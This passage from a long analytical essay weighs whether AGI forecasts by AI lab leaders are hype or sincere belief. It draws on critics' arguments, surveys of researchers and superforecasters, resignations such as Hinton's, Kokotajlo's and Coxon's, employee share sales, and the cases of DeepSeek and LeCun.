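4. The ten years pass without AGI. By then companies have built data centres and governments have made plans, so many of the people involved would rather accept a new date than admit that they wasted the money.

AGI talk can work as hype without anyone lying. A founder may believe the forecast, a rival may only fear falling behind, and a journalist may report the spending accurately.

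A made-up example shows how little belief the second step requires. Suppose AGI would be worth $1 trillion to whoever built it, and two equally good labs must each spend $10 billion to compete. If p is the probability that the race produces AGI at all, each lab expects to gain:

p × $1 trillion ÷ 2 − $10 billion

This is positive whenever p is above 2%. A lab that puts the chance at 3% would therefore spend the $10 billion, and outsiders might wrongly conclude that it was confident.

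Pollock and Williams argue in *Hype not noise* that hype is no longer chaotic and has become "structured, calculable, and governable". Experienced investors know that founders exaggerate, and if investors routinely discount what founders tell them, honest founders have to exaggerate too. If an investor halves every probability a founder gives, a founder who sincerely puts the chance of success at 30% has to say 60% for the investor to end up at 30%. The 60% claim is hype, even though it gives the investor an accurate idea of what the founder believes.

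A promise that organises an industry can also come true. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. He later said that his law had almost driven the semiconductor industry "rather than just recording its progress", according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. But the Reagan administration spent $1 billion in the 1980s on a Strategic Computing Initiative that failed by its own standards, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies. The initiative's supporters had hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI. So we cannot tell whether people will build AGI from the evidence that they are organising themselves around its promise.

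### Why a vague promise lasts

Hype about a product usually fades if the product disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, the sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI attracts a more durable kind. He defines deep hype as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, sustained by so many uncertainties that the promises are nearly impossible to check now. He finds nine areas of uncertainty, four about AGI itself and five about its consequences.

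| Area | What is uncertain | An example he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | What "general" means | Most papers on AGI don't define "general purpose" |
| Application | What AGI would do | Hassabis hopes it will cure diseases and find new sources of energy |
| Temporal | When it will arrive | Forecasts by Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis |
| Value | How it would make money | The reported $100 billion profit test |
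| Governance | Who should control it | Altman warned US senators of its dangers, while the psychologist Gary Marcus told them it was not close |
| Economic | Whether it would bring abundance or unemployment | Altman expects the prices of many goods to fall dramatically |
| Geopolitical | Which country would gain power | Military analysts compare it to nuclear technology |
| Existential | Whether it would save or destroy humanity | Goertzel imagines people uploading their minds, while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warns of disaster |
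| Ethical | Whether there is a duty to build it | The investor Marc Andreessen says that slowing AI down will cost lives |

Each uncertainty gives supporters a way to explain away failures. If AGI is late, they can say nobody knew the date, and if a system disappoints, they can say it was never meant to be AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that the uncertainty creates a business opportunity. Altman co-founded Worldcoin, which offers a form of digital identity for a world full of AI, so he profits from a problem that his other company, OpenAI, is helping to create.

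This describes claims like Altman's "few thousand days" well, because that claim has no definition and no firm deadline. It fits less well where executives gave dates and numbers, as Amodei did about code, because anyone could check those and several people did.

Belsunces Gonçalves illustrates his argument with public statements and documents. He did not sample them systematically or compare them with what the same people said in private, so his evidence bears on the effects of AGI talk and hardly at all on whether the speakers believed it. He shows how vagueness could help raise money but does not measure how much it did. He writes that changing timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he does not compare the two. He also cites Legg's 2011 forecast as an example of the claim that AGI is "just around the corner", although Legg's date was then about 17 years away.

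Hanna and Bender, a sociologist and a linguist, argue that the vagueness of the word "AGI" helps executives avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. Their best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has said that we shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Anyone who assumes AGI could solve any problem can use the same reasoning to dismiss any harm AI does now.

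Some of Hanna and Bender's other examples are weaker. The governor of California's suggestion that AI could help with traffic and homelessness was about AI in general rather than AGI. They also wrote that promises of AGI were helping to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives had just passed. The Senate removed the ban four weeks later by 99 votes to 1, so those promises had less political influence than the example suggests.

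Like Belsunces Gonçalves, they mostly use public statements and decisions, which are evidence of the effects of AGI talk. But they also call claims of AGI "a cover", which implies that someone is hiding something. One of their examples suggests the opposite. Sutskever used to lead OpenAI's staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!", which they cite as a sign of how mystical the term had become. The chants may have been good for morale, but it would be odd for a chief scientist to lead them in front of colleagues if he thought AGI was a sales pitch.

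### Making AGI sound inevitable

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares how Altman and Amodei describe the future in two essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which contains the "few thousand days" forecast, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's essay is short and sounds like prophecy, whereas Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett finds that both rely on the same four rhetorical moves.

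Amodei and Altman both begin by distancing themselves from hype. Amodei says he dislikes it when heads of AI companies talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts that AI could eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. Both also present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman traces a path from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this makes AGI sound like a fact of nature, when particular people chose to pay for it.

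Both writers also admit there are risks but soon return to optimism. Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Both make their companies seem indispensable by describing futures that depend on the technology those companies sell, but neither mentions revenue, competitors or obligations to investors.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so important and abstract that it takes priority over everything else. It argued that treating AGI as inevitable gives governments an excuse not to regulate existing AI. Treating it as always near also justifies more spending on computing power, which favours the few companies that already have the most.

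AI Now drew on policies, press reports, executives' statements and research by other critics. These are evidence of the effects of AGI talk, and the policies at least show that governments acted as if the race mattered. But AI Now exaggerated what the labs had said when it wrote that AI firms "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", citing Altman's blog post of January 2025 and a Microsoft paper about GPT-4. Altman gave no date for AGI in that post, and the Microsoft researchers claimed only to have seen "sparks" of it.

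Barkett is more careful and acknowledges that he has no evidence of how readers reacted, so he can describe what the essays seem designed to do but not whether they did it. He also has only two essays, and no comparable lab whose head wrote differently. He concludes that running a frontier lab pushes people towards this kind of writing. That may be true, but his four moves might turn up in almost any optimistic essay about a new technology. To rule this out, he would need to look at essays on subjects other than AI by people who don't run a lab.

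Barkett is also too harsh in one of his readings. He grants that Amodei made a real effort to work out what would limit progress, such as the time experiments take, but says this mainly served to make optimistic conclusions look reasoned. Yet considering those limits also changed one of Amodei's conclusions. He was open to AI producing 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

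### Whether anyone has to intend it

Critics disagree about whether hype is deliberate. Barkett thinks the contrast between Amodei's dislike of prophets and his own predictions shows how strongly Amodei's position shapes what he writes, and says it "is not evidence of bad faith". *Expanding hype literacy to protect democracy* (2026) calls hype "a deliberate project" that steers people's sense of what is possible towards futures that often benefit elites.

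Both views appear in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, a podcast about the research group Hype Studies. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Belsunces Gonçalves and the political scientist Jascha Bareis, who both helped to found the group, and Marché Arends, an investigative journalist in Cape Town. Bareis pointed out that a journalist who wants clicks can spread a claim without having invented it. Arends treated hype as a tool that powerful people use for "ideological control", and wanted to know who was accountable for it.

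To show that hype is deliberate, critics need evidence of what its makers intended. Public essays are poor evidence of this, because a true believer and a cynic could publish the same one. In September 2026 Bender and Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to new essays by Altman, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Altman had announced that we were already in "the Singularity", a supposed point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. According to the description of the episode, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), they hoped "to unearth the core motivations" behind such writing. The diary and emails from Musk's lawsuit are much better evidence of motives, and in them OpenAI's founders wrote about AGI as something they expected someone to build.

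The critics would have a stronger case if they didn't claim that the labs hype AGI on purpose. If AGI talk works as hype even when the people talking are sincere, evidence of sincere belief in a diary doesn't refute the argument.

### What investors would have funded anyway

To know how much money AGI talk has raised, one has to compare two amounts:

effect of AGI talk = money raised with it − money the same company would have raised without it

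We know the first amount fairly well. None of these critics has estimated the second, and no amount of close reading will supply it.

Some evidence suggests that AGI talk can make a large difference to fundraising. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion when it probably had little to offer investors besides his reputation and its goal of superintelligence. But OpenAI needed a product by 2020 to attract more investment, Nadella had ordinary commercial reasons to fund it, and investors were still keen in August 2025, when Altman was playing down the term AGI.

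We would expect this pattern from Brown and Michael's work. AGI talk probably mattered a lot to DeepMind in 2010, when it had only a promise to offer. It should matter much less to a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though investors may still pay more for its shares if they expect AGI. To measure the effect, researchers could compare companies that have similar products and revenue but differ in how much they talk about AGI. Investors' internal memos would be even better evidence, and the lawsuit has already made some of Microsoft's public.

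### A theory that fits every statement

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI hype draws on both exaggerated hopes and fears. AI Now says that warnings about extinction often have the same effect as optimism, because they make AI seem all-powerful. Altman has said that after AGI the world "mostly goes on in mostly the same way", which Belsunces Gonçalves sees as part of a useful ambiguity. Bareis told Hendrix that even criticism of hype can be "swallowed by hype", because it draws attention to the original claim.

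So critics of AGI talk can count hope, fear, modesty and criticism all as evidence of hype. This can make sense if they claim only that the talk attracts attention, since both praise and scandal can do that. But they still need to measure the effect, for example by checking whether investors put in more money, or officials wrote weaker laws, after hearing one kind of statement and not another.

The theory has a worse problem as evidence about belief. If an insincere executive is just as likely as a sincere one to make hopeful, frightened or modest statements, those statements should not change anyone's mind about the executive's sincerity.

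Several findings would count against the critics' account of the effects of AGI talk. Investors' records might show that they ignored it and valued the labs on their sales. Labs that avoided the subject might raise as much money as similar labs that discussed it. Or lab heads might mostly keep their predicted dates and meet them, whereas the critics expect them to keep replacing those dates. The record on this last point is mixed so far, as Musk's and Legg's forecasts show.

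Bareis told Hendrix that he dreams of a "hype observatory" that would trace new claims at an early stage and warn policymakers about those with no plausible basis. This could make the theory easier to test, because the observatory's staff would have to say in advance which claims they expected to fail, and outsiders could then check their record as they check Amodei's.

### How the critics' claims fared in 2026

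Some of the critics took positions on what AI could do. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI functions as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", and he compares it to nuclear fusion, which always seems just out of reach. If AGI is feasible, though, much of what he calls fiction is a forecast with an uncertain date. AI Now endorsed the view that AI cannot create anything and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made.

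Mathematical results from 2026 contradict AI Now's claim, because a system that could only remix existing answers could not have solved problems that nobody had answered. De Toffoli and Duede list some of these results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and in September OpenAI released a proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most prestigious open problem in mathematics.

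These results do not amount to AGI, and present methods may not be able to achieve it. But describing AGI talk as detached from technical progress, as Belsunces Gonçalves did in 2025, is no longer reasonable.

De Toffoli and Duede do not deny that AI produces these results. They argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs do not qualify because they give people no insight. That is a serious argument about what mathematics is for, but it is very different from the earlier claim that AI cannot produce anything new. The difference matters when judging whether the labs' predictions were empty.

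Belsunces Gonçalves made a different prediction in March 2026, telling Hendrix that AI was "incapable of delivering the profit that it promises". Anthropic's annualised revenue has since grown to tens of billions of dollars, but that figure doesn't account for costs, and Hendrix put the investment in AI in the trillions. Belsunces Gonçalves could still be right that investors as a group will lose money, even if the technology works.

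The older sociology has held up better because it never assumed that promises must fail. Borup and colleagues' general idea fits 2026 quite well. Forecasts of AGI helped the labs raise money, which they spent on computing power and researchers, and the resulting models made the forecasts more plausible.

### Power and accountability

Hendrix asked his guests how Hype Studies could keep up with real advances in AI. Bareis replied that before calling AI useful, one has to ask "what shall AI solve" and whether it creates new problems for policymakers, such as deepfakes. Arends asked "at what cost", and said that some people who train language models earn 25 cents an hour. Belsunces Gonçalves conceded more, saying that AI was challenging the categories people use to think about intelligence and that the left needed new political ideas in response.

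The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) contains a stronger version of this reply. The association objected that no human could claim to understand the proof, which a computer had checked. It also argued that programs able to investigate deep mathematical questions are now "instruments of power", and that the few companies controlling them urgently need democratic oversight. This argument gets stronger as AI improves, because labs that can build AGI could gain power over everyone else, whereas labs chasing a fantasy would mainly be wasting investors' money.

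The argument also holds if lab leaders are sincere, since their sincerity gives voters no more control over the companies. Barkett takes a similar position. He says he is not arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AGI, and he proposes public forums in which their companies would have to appear as businesses with interests of their own. There, an official could ask what a company would gain from a policy without first proving that its chief executive was lying.

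The association accuses the companies of using mathematical milestones as "little more than publicity for the superintelligence that they wish to build". It takes for granted that they do want to build it, so some of the labs' angriest critics in 2026 treat the goal as real even though they see the announcements as advertising.

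## Surveys, resignations and self-funded labs, 2023–2026

If the labs' forecasts come from their need for money, people who don't need the money should expect AGI later, and on the whole they do. In January 2025 Amodei said at Davos that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. Altman told Bloomberg that someone would probably develop AGI before President Trump's term ended. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted these dates with the slower progress the average expert expected. But money is only one possible reason for the gap. The labs could also have better information, or people who expect AGI soon could be more likely to join them.

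### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers four times. For the first survey, in 2016, her team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of them (21%) answered. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%.

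The surveys don't use the term AGI. Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

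| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

These answers contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet in 2023 respondents' date for occupations was 69 years after their date for tasks, which was 2047. Amodei's dates are only about 20 years earlier than 2047, so changing the wording of the question moved the date more than three times as far as the gap between respondents and Amodei. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind.

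Changes over time are more informative, because the team has kept the questions almost identical. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward 13 years in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT came out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI.

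A combined date also does not show how much people disagree. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If they do this by averaging, the result for 2047 is 50% whether everyone gives 50% or half give 90% and half give 10%. The 2023 forecast also gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027. Amodei was therefore well outside the average view, though the average researcher did not think his date was absurd.

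AI Impacts has tried to find out whether the 15% who answered its survey were unusual. Grace explains in its *FAQ* that the invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the team paid respondents. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast earlier. These checks make a large bias less likely, although AI Impacts was defending its own survey.

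AI Impacts published a fourth survey in 2026, but the 1,580 respondents had answered in 2024, before AI wrote most of the code at any lab or solved a famous problem in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Alexander reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. In a newer survey, described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

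### Doubting a method is different from giving a date

Critics of the labs more often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saying much the same about language models.

This is a view about a method, and it doesn't tell us when the respondents expected AGI. Suppose a researcher sees a 15% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2035. If it doesn't, she sees a 40% chance that someone will find the missing ideas and make them work by then. Her overall probability is:

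0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.49

A researcher can be among the 76% in the AAAI survey who thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and still think AGI within about ten years is as likely as not. A colleague who agrees with her about scaling but puts the chance of finding the missing ideas at 2% would put the chance of AGI in that period at 17%. Both fall in the 76%, so the AAAI result can't be used to tell their forecasts apart.

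The labs have also changed their approach since the survey, for example by using much more reinforcement learning. The survey result still counts against the strongest form of the scaling hypothesis. It also counts against Altman's claim in January 2025 to know how to build AGI, if he meant only that OpenAI would make its models bigger.

### Outside forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In spring 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To qualify, an AI system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median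 date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, although medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly. The panel's definition is much stricter than Legg's minimal AGI, which only has to do what most people typically can, so both could be right even if minimal AGI arrived twenty years before the panel's date.

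Two AI forecasting groups took a very different view that November. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish person on the team, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slowed down. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, the other group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

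The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of a METR study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The speed-up due to AI alone is then:

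1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues rounded this to 1.7 and calculated that it put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario their group had published in 2025. The result depends heavily on METR's assumptions. When METR changed how it estimated the difficulty of the test questions, the figure of 1.9 varied from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only 8%.

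METR's staff examined the evidence themselves, which is much better than relying on Anthropic's account. But the public version of the report omits the evidence for one important conclusion, that faster growth in training compute can't explain the acceleration, so readers have to trust METR on this point. The November forecasts are less independent of the labs than they look, because the most important data came from inside one of them.

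The group's forecast is more credible because it has published evidence that it was wrong and has moved its dates before. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Still, these forecasters are famous for a scenario set in 2027, and they have now returned to 2027 "after all", as the title of their update puts it. Although they have no lab to fund, returning to that date would benefit their reputation.

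### What lab staff expect

No survey of lab staff is as large as those of AI researchers in general. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the closest substitute. It draws on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The 25 included seven from frontier labs, four who had left such labs and nine academics.

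Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more likely to think large obstacles remained. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. Twenty of the 25 researchers nevertheless ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

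The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues also used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to help sort the interviewees' positions into categories. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the numbers.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. According to the statement, leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". When the list had 1,134 signatories, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, 2026).

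Hundreds of people at the labs take fast progress seriously enough to sign a statement about it, but we don't know what share of staff agree, because nobody asked those who didn't sign. Signing was also fairly safe for most of them, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed too. However, nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, so they can't have signed to gain personal recognition.

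### Information, selection or money?

Lab employees have seen models that outsiders haven't. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and remember the arguments against further progress that "just turned out to be false".

Outsiders' short-term forecasts suggest that this experience has some value. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring 2026 survey, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round in which AI's benchmark results also exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

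*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts surveyed in 2025 saw only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter put it at 81%. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, so the more optimistic experts' forecasts were much better.

So better information, or at least a better sense of the trend, explains part of the gap. But the labs' leaders have also predicted advances too early, as Musk did with superhuman AI and Amodei did with code. An employee who has used a model due out next spring knows something about the next year, but much less about when one system will be able to do every job.

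Selection also explains part of the gap. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs. Armstrong's 2012 figures, which predate the large investments, showed a similar gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project are selected in the same way, since few people devote their careers to forecasting something they think is fifty years away. Superforecasters are a better check because they earn the title by being accurate on many subjects. In spring 2026, their forecast was still 2047. That is the best evidence that the labs' timelines are too short, although it rests on a strict definition and predates the autumn's results.

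The influence of money is harder to isolate. Sceptics in the interviews pointed out that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. But academics have incentives too. One lab researcher said that people at universities avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Legg had described the same fear in 2009. Professors' longer timelines are therefore not a neutral standard for judging those of the labs.

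The best-known people who gave up money by leaving the labs don't expect AGI later than their former colleagues do, which suggests that money isn't the main reason for short timelines.

### What three people gave up

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's language models, left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but that month he predicted 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

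Resigning from a senior job was not a great financial sacrifice for Hinton, who was 75 and had sold a company to Google for $44 million ten years earlier. His change of mind is better evidence than his resignation. He had spent his career trying to make neural networks work, and then told the public that his success might be a disaster. Alexander cites Hinton as an expert with no tie to a major AI company. That was true after he resigned, but he had worked at Google for a decade and changed his mind while there.

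Kokotajlo risked much more when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. By his account, the shares he could have lost made up about 85% of his family's wealth. A few weeks later, after the news site Vox reported on the agreement, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept his shares.

So he didn't lose the money. This hardly weakens the evidence, because he expected to lose it when he refused. He put the chance of AGI by 2027 at about 50% and had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly when it arrived. But he kept the shares, so he still stood to gain from OpenAI's success when he started publishing forecasts of very rapid progress.

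Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months, after an earlier job at OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, so Coxon left two months too early to own any. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

If Coxon had only wanted attention, he could have waited until November and had the shares as well. He told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. But he still owned OpenAI shares, which could also rise in value if people came to believe that AI was extremely powerful.

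Coxon may have found the money easier to give up than most people would, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone by 2030 has less use for savings. That makes his resignation better evidence of what he believes, since someone without that fear would have had more reason to stay.

In his resignation post, quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that his colleagues sincerely thought AI might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the labs' leaders have been understating their fears in public rather than exaggerating them.

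That is one person's account of private conversations. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had not resigned, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply was embarrassing for Anthropic, and he presumably had shares to lose.

| Person | What they risked | What they lost | What they believed |
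|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | A senior job near the end of his career | The job | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Shares worth up to $2 million | None of the shares | Even odds of AGI by 2027 |
| Coxon, 2026 | Anthropic shares, probably worth millions | All of those shares | AI could kill everyone by 2030 |

After they left, all three still expected powerful AI soon, so it is very unlikely that they had only been repeating a sales pitch. This is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because people can keep a belief they formed when they had a financial reason to hold it.

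The resignations we hear about are also not a representative sample. A researcher who leaves because AI may destroy the world has an urgent reason to announce it, and Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. One who leaves after deciding that AGI is decades away will probably just take another job. Famous resignations therefore show that some staff are sincere, but not how common doubt is.

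### Those who stay, sell or start again

Most people at the labs have made no such sacrifice. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and kept his job. Staying is compatible with almost any belief about AGI, because someone who thinks it is close and dangerous may stay to make it safer, and someone who stays for the salary may give the same explanation.

Critics could reasonably ask why employees sell their shares if they expect AGI to make their company extremely rich. In October 2025 OpenAI allowed current and former employees to sell up to $10.3 billion of shares, and they sold about $6.6 billion.

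A believer can have good reasons to sell. Suppose an employee's whole wealth is in company shares, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that they will become worth five times as much and a 50% chance that they will become worthless. On average, each dollar would turn into $2.50. The Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, gives the share of her wealth she should keep at risk:

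p − (1 − p) ÷ b = 0.5 − 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375

Here p is the chance of success and b is the profit on each dollar if she succeeds. She should sell more than 60% of her shares, even though she expects them to do extremely well on average. Employees who think AGI will be a catastrophe may also want to sell so that they can spend or donate the money while there is time. The sale is therefore weak evidence of what the sellers believed. The unused third of the allowance is slightly better evidence, since it suggests that many employees expected the price to rise, though they could have expected that from ChatGPT's sales alone.

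Other people left one lab for another. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. His move suggests that he agreed with OpenAI that someone would build powerful AI, but disagreed about how to do it.

Sutskever left OpenAI the same month and founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to *AI Culture*, an unsigned web page. A founder who didn't believe in superintelligence would also have accepted those terms, so the money is no evidence that Sutskever did. Like Silver's first round, the investment mainly shows how much a famous founder can raise without a product. Sutskever's emails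 from 2016 and 2017 are much better evidence of what he believed.

### DeepSeek and LeCun

The simplest way to test whether investors cause AGI talk would be to look at a lab that has no investors. DeepSeek came close in its early years. Liang Wenfeng founded it in China in 2023 with funding from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, and said from the start that its aim was AGI.

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive in our lifetimes. He also said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, that the company had no plans to raise any in the near future, and that the American ban on selling advanced chips to China was holding it back. So a founder who was not looking for investors also thought AGI could be only a few years away, though his range was wider than most American lab leaders gave.

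Liang was also going against local opinion. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that companies in China mostly "just want to use AI to make some money", and that people there think an intelligence explosion is a long way off.

This is good evidence that a lab can aim for AGI without needing to impress investors. But Liang still had to recruit researchers, and an ambitious goal helps with that. He is also an example of selection, because he had made his fortune trading shares with machine learning and could afford to bet on his own beliefs. The comparison only covers the period when High-Flyer funded the lab, because once a lab seeks outside money, its founder's forecasts are open to the same suspicion as Altman's.

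LeCun, by contrast, has raised a lot of money while rejecting the labs' approach. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI and that machines need to learn how the physical world works, for instance from video.

LeCun's doubts about language models now help his company, because investors have little reason to back an alternative if language models are enough. Alexander mentions the $3 billion company right after noting that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, are alarmed about AI and LeCun is not. If Alexander means that LeCun's business explains his views, the dates don't fit, because LeCun was already criticising language models while he worked for Meta, which was spending billions on them. The test that supports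 Legg's sincerity therefore supports LeCun's too.

A founder can raise a billion dollars without claiming that language models will soon become AGI, as LeCun did and as Silver did with a company built around reinforcement learning. But both offered investors another route to extremely capable AI, so their fundraising doesn't show how much a founder could raise after telling investors that AGI was fifty years away.

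## Danger warnings and the Anthropic prospectus, 2026

On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Nine days later Dario Amodei wrote that the labs were improving AI too fast, and Sam Altman agreed with him. Critics saw both statements as advertising, reasoning that a product must be powerful if it needs slowing down. In late October Anthropic published its share prospectus, so readers can compare the lab's essays with what it told investors, knowing it could be sued for false statements.

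### The AGI era and the calls to slow down

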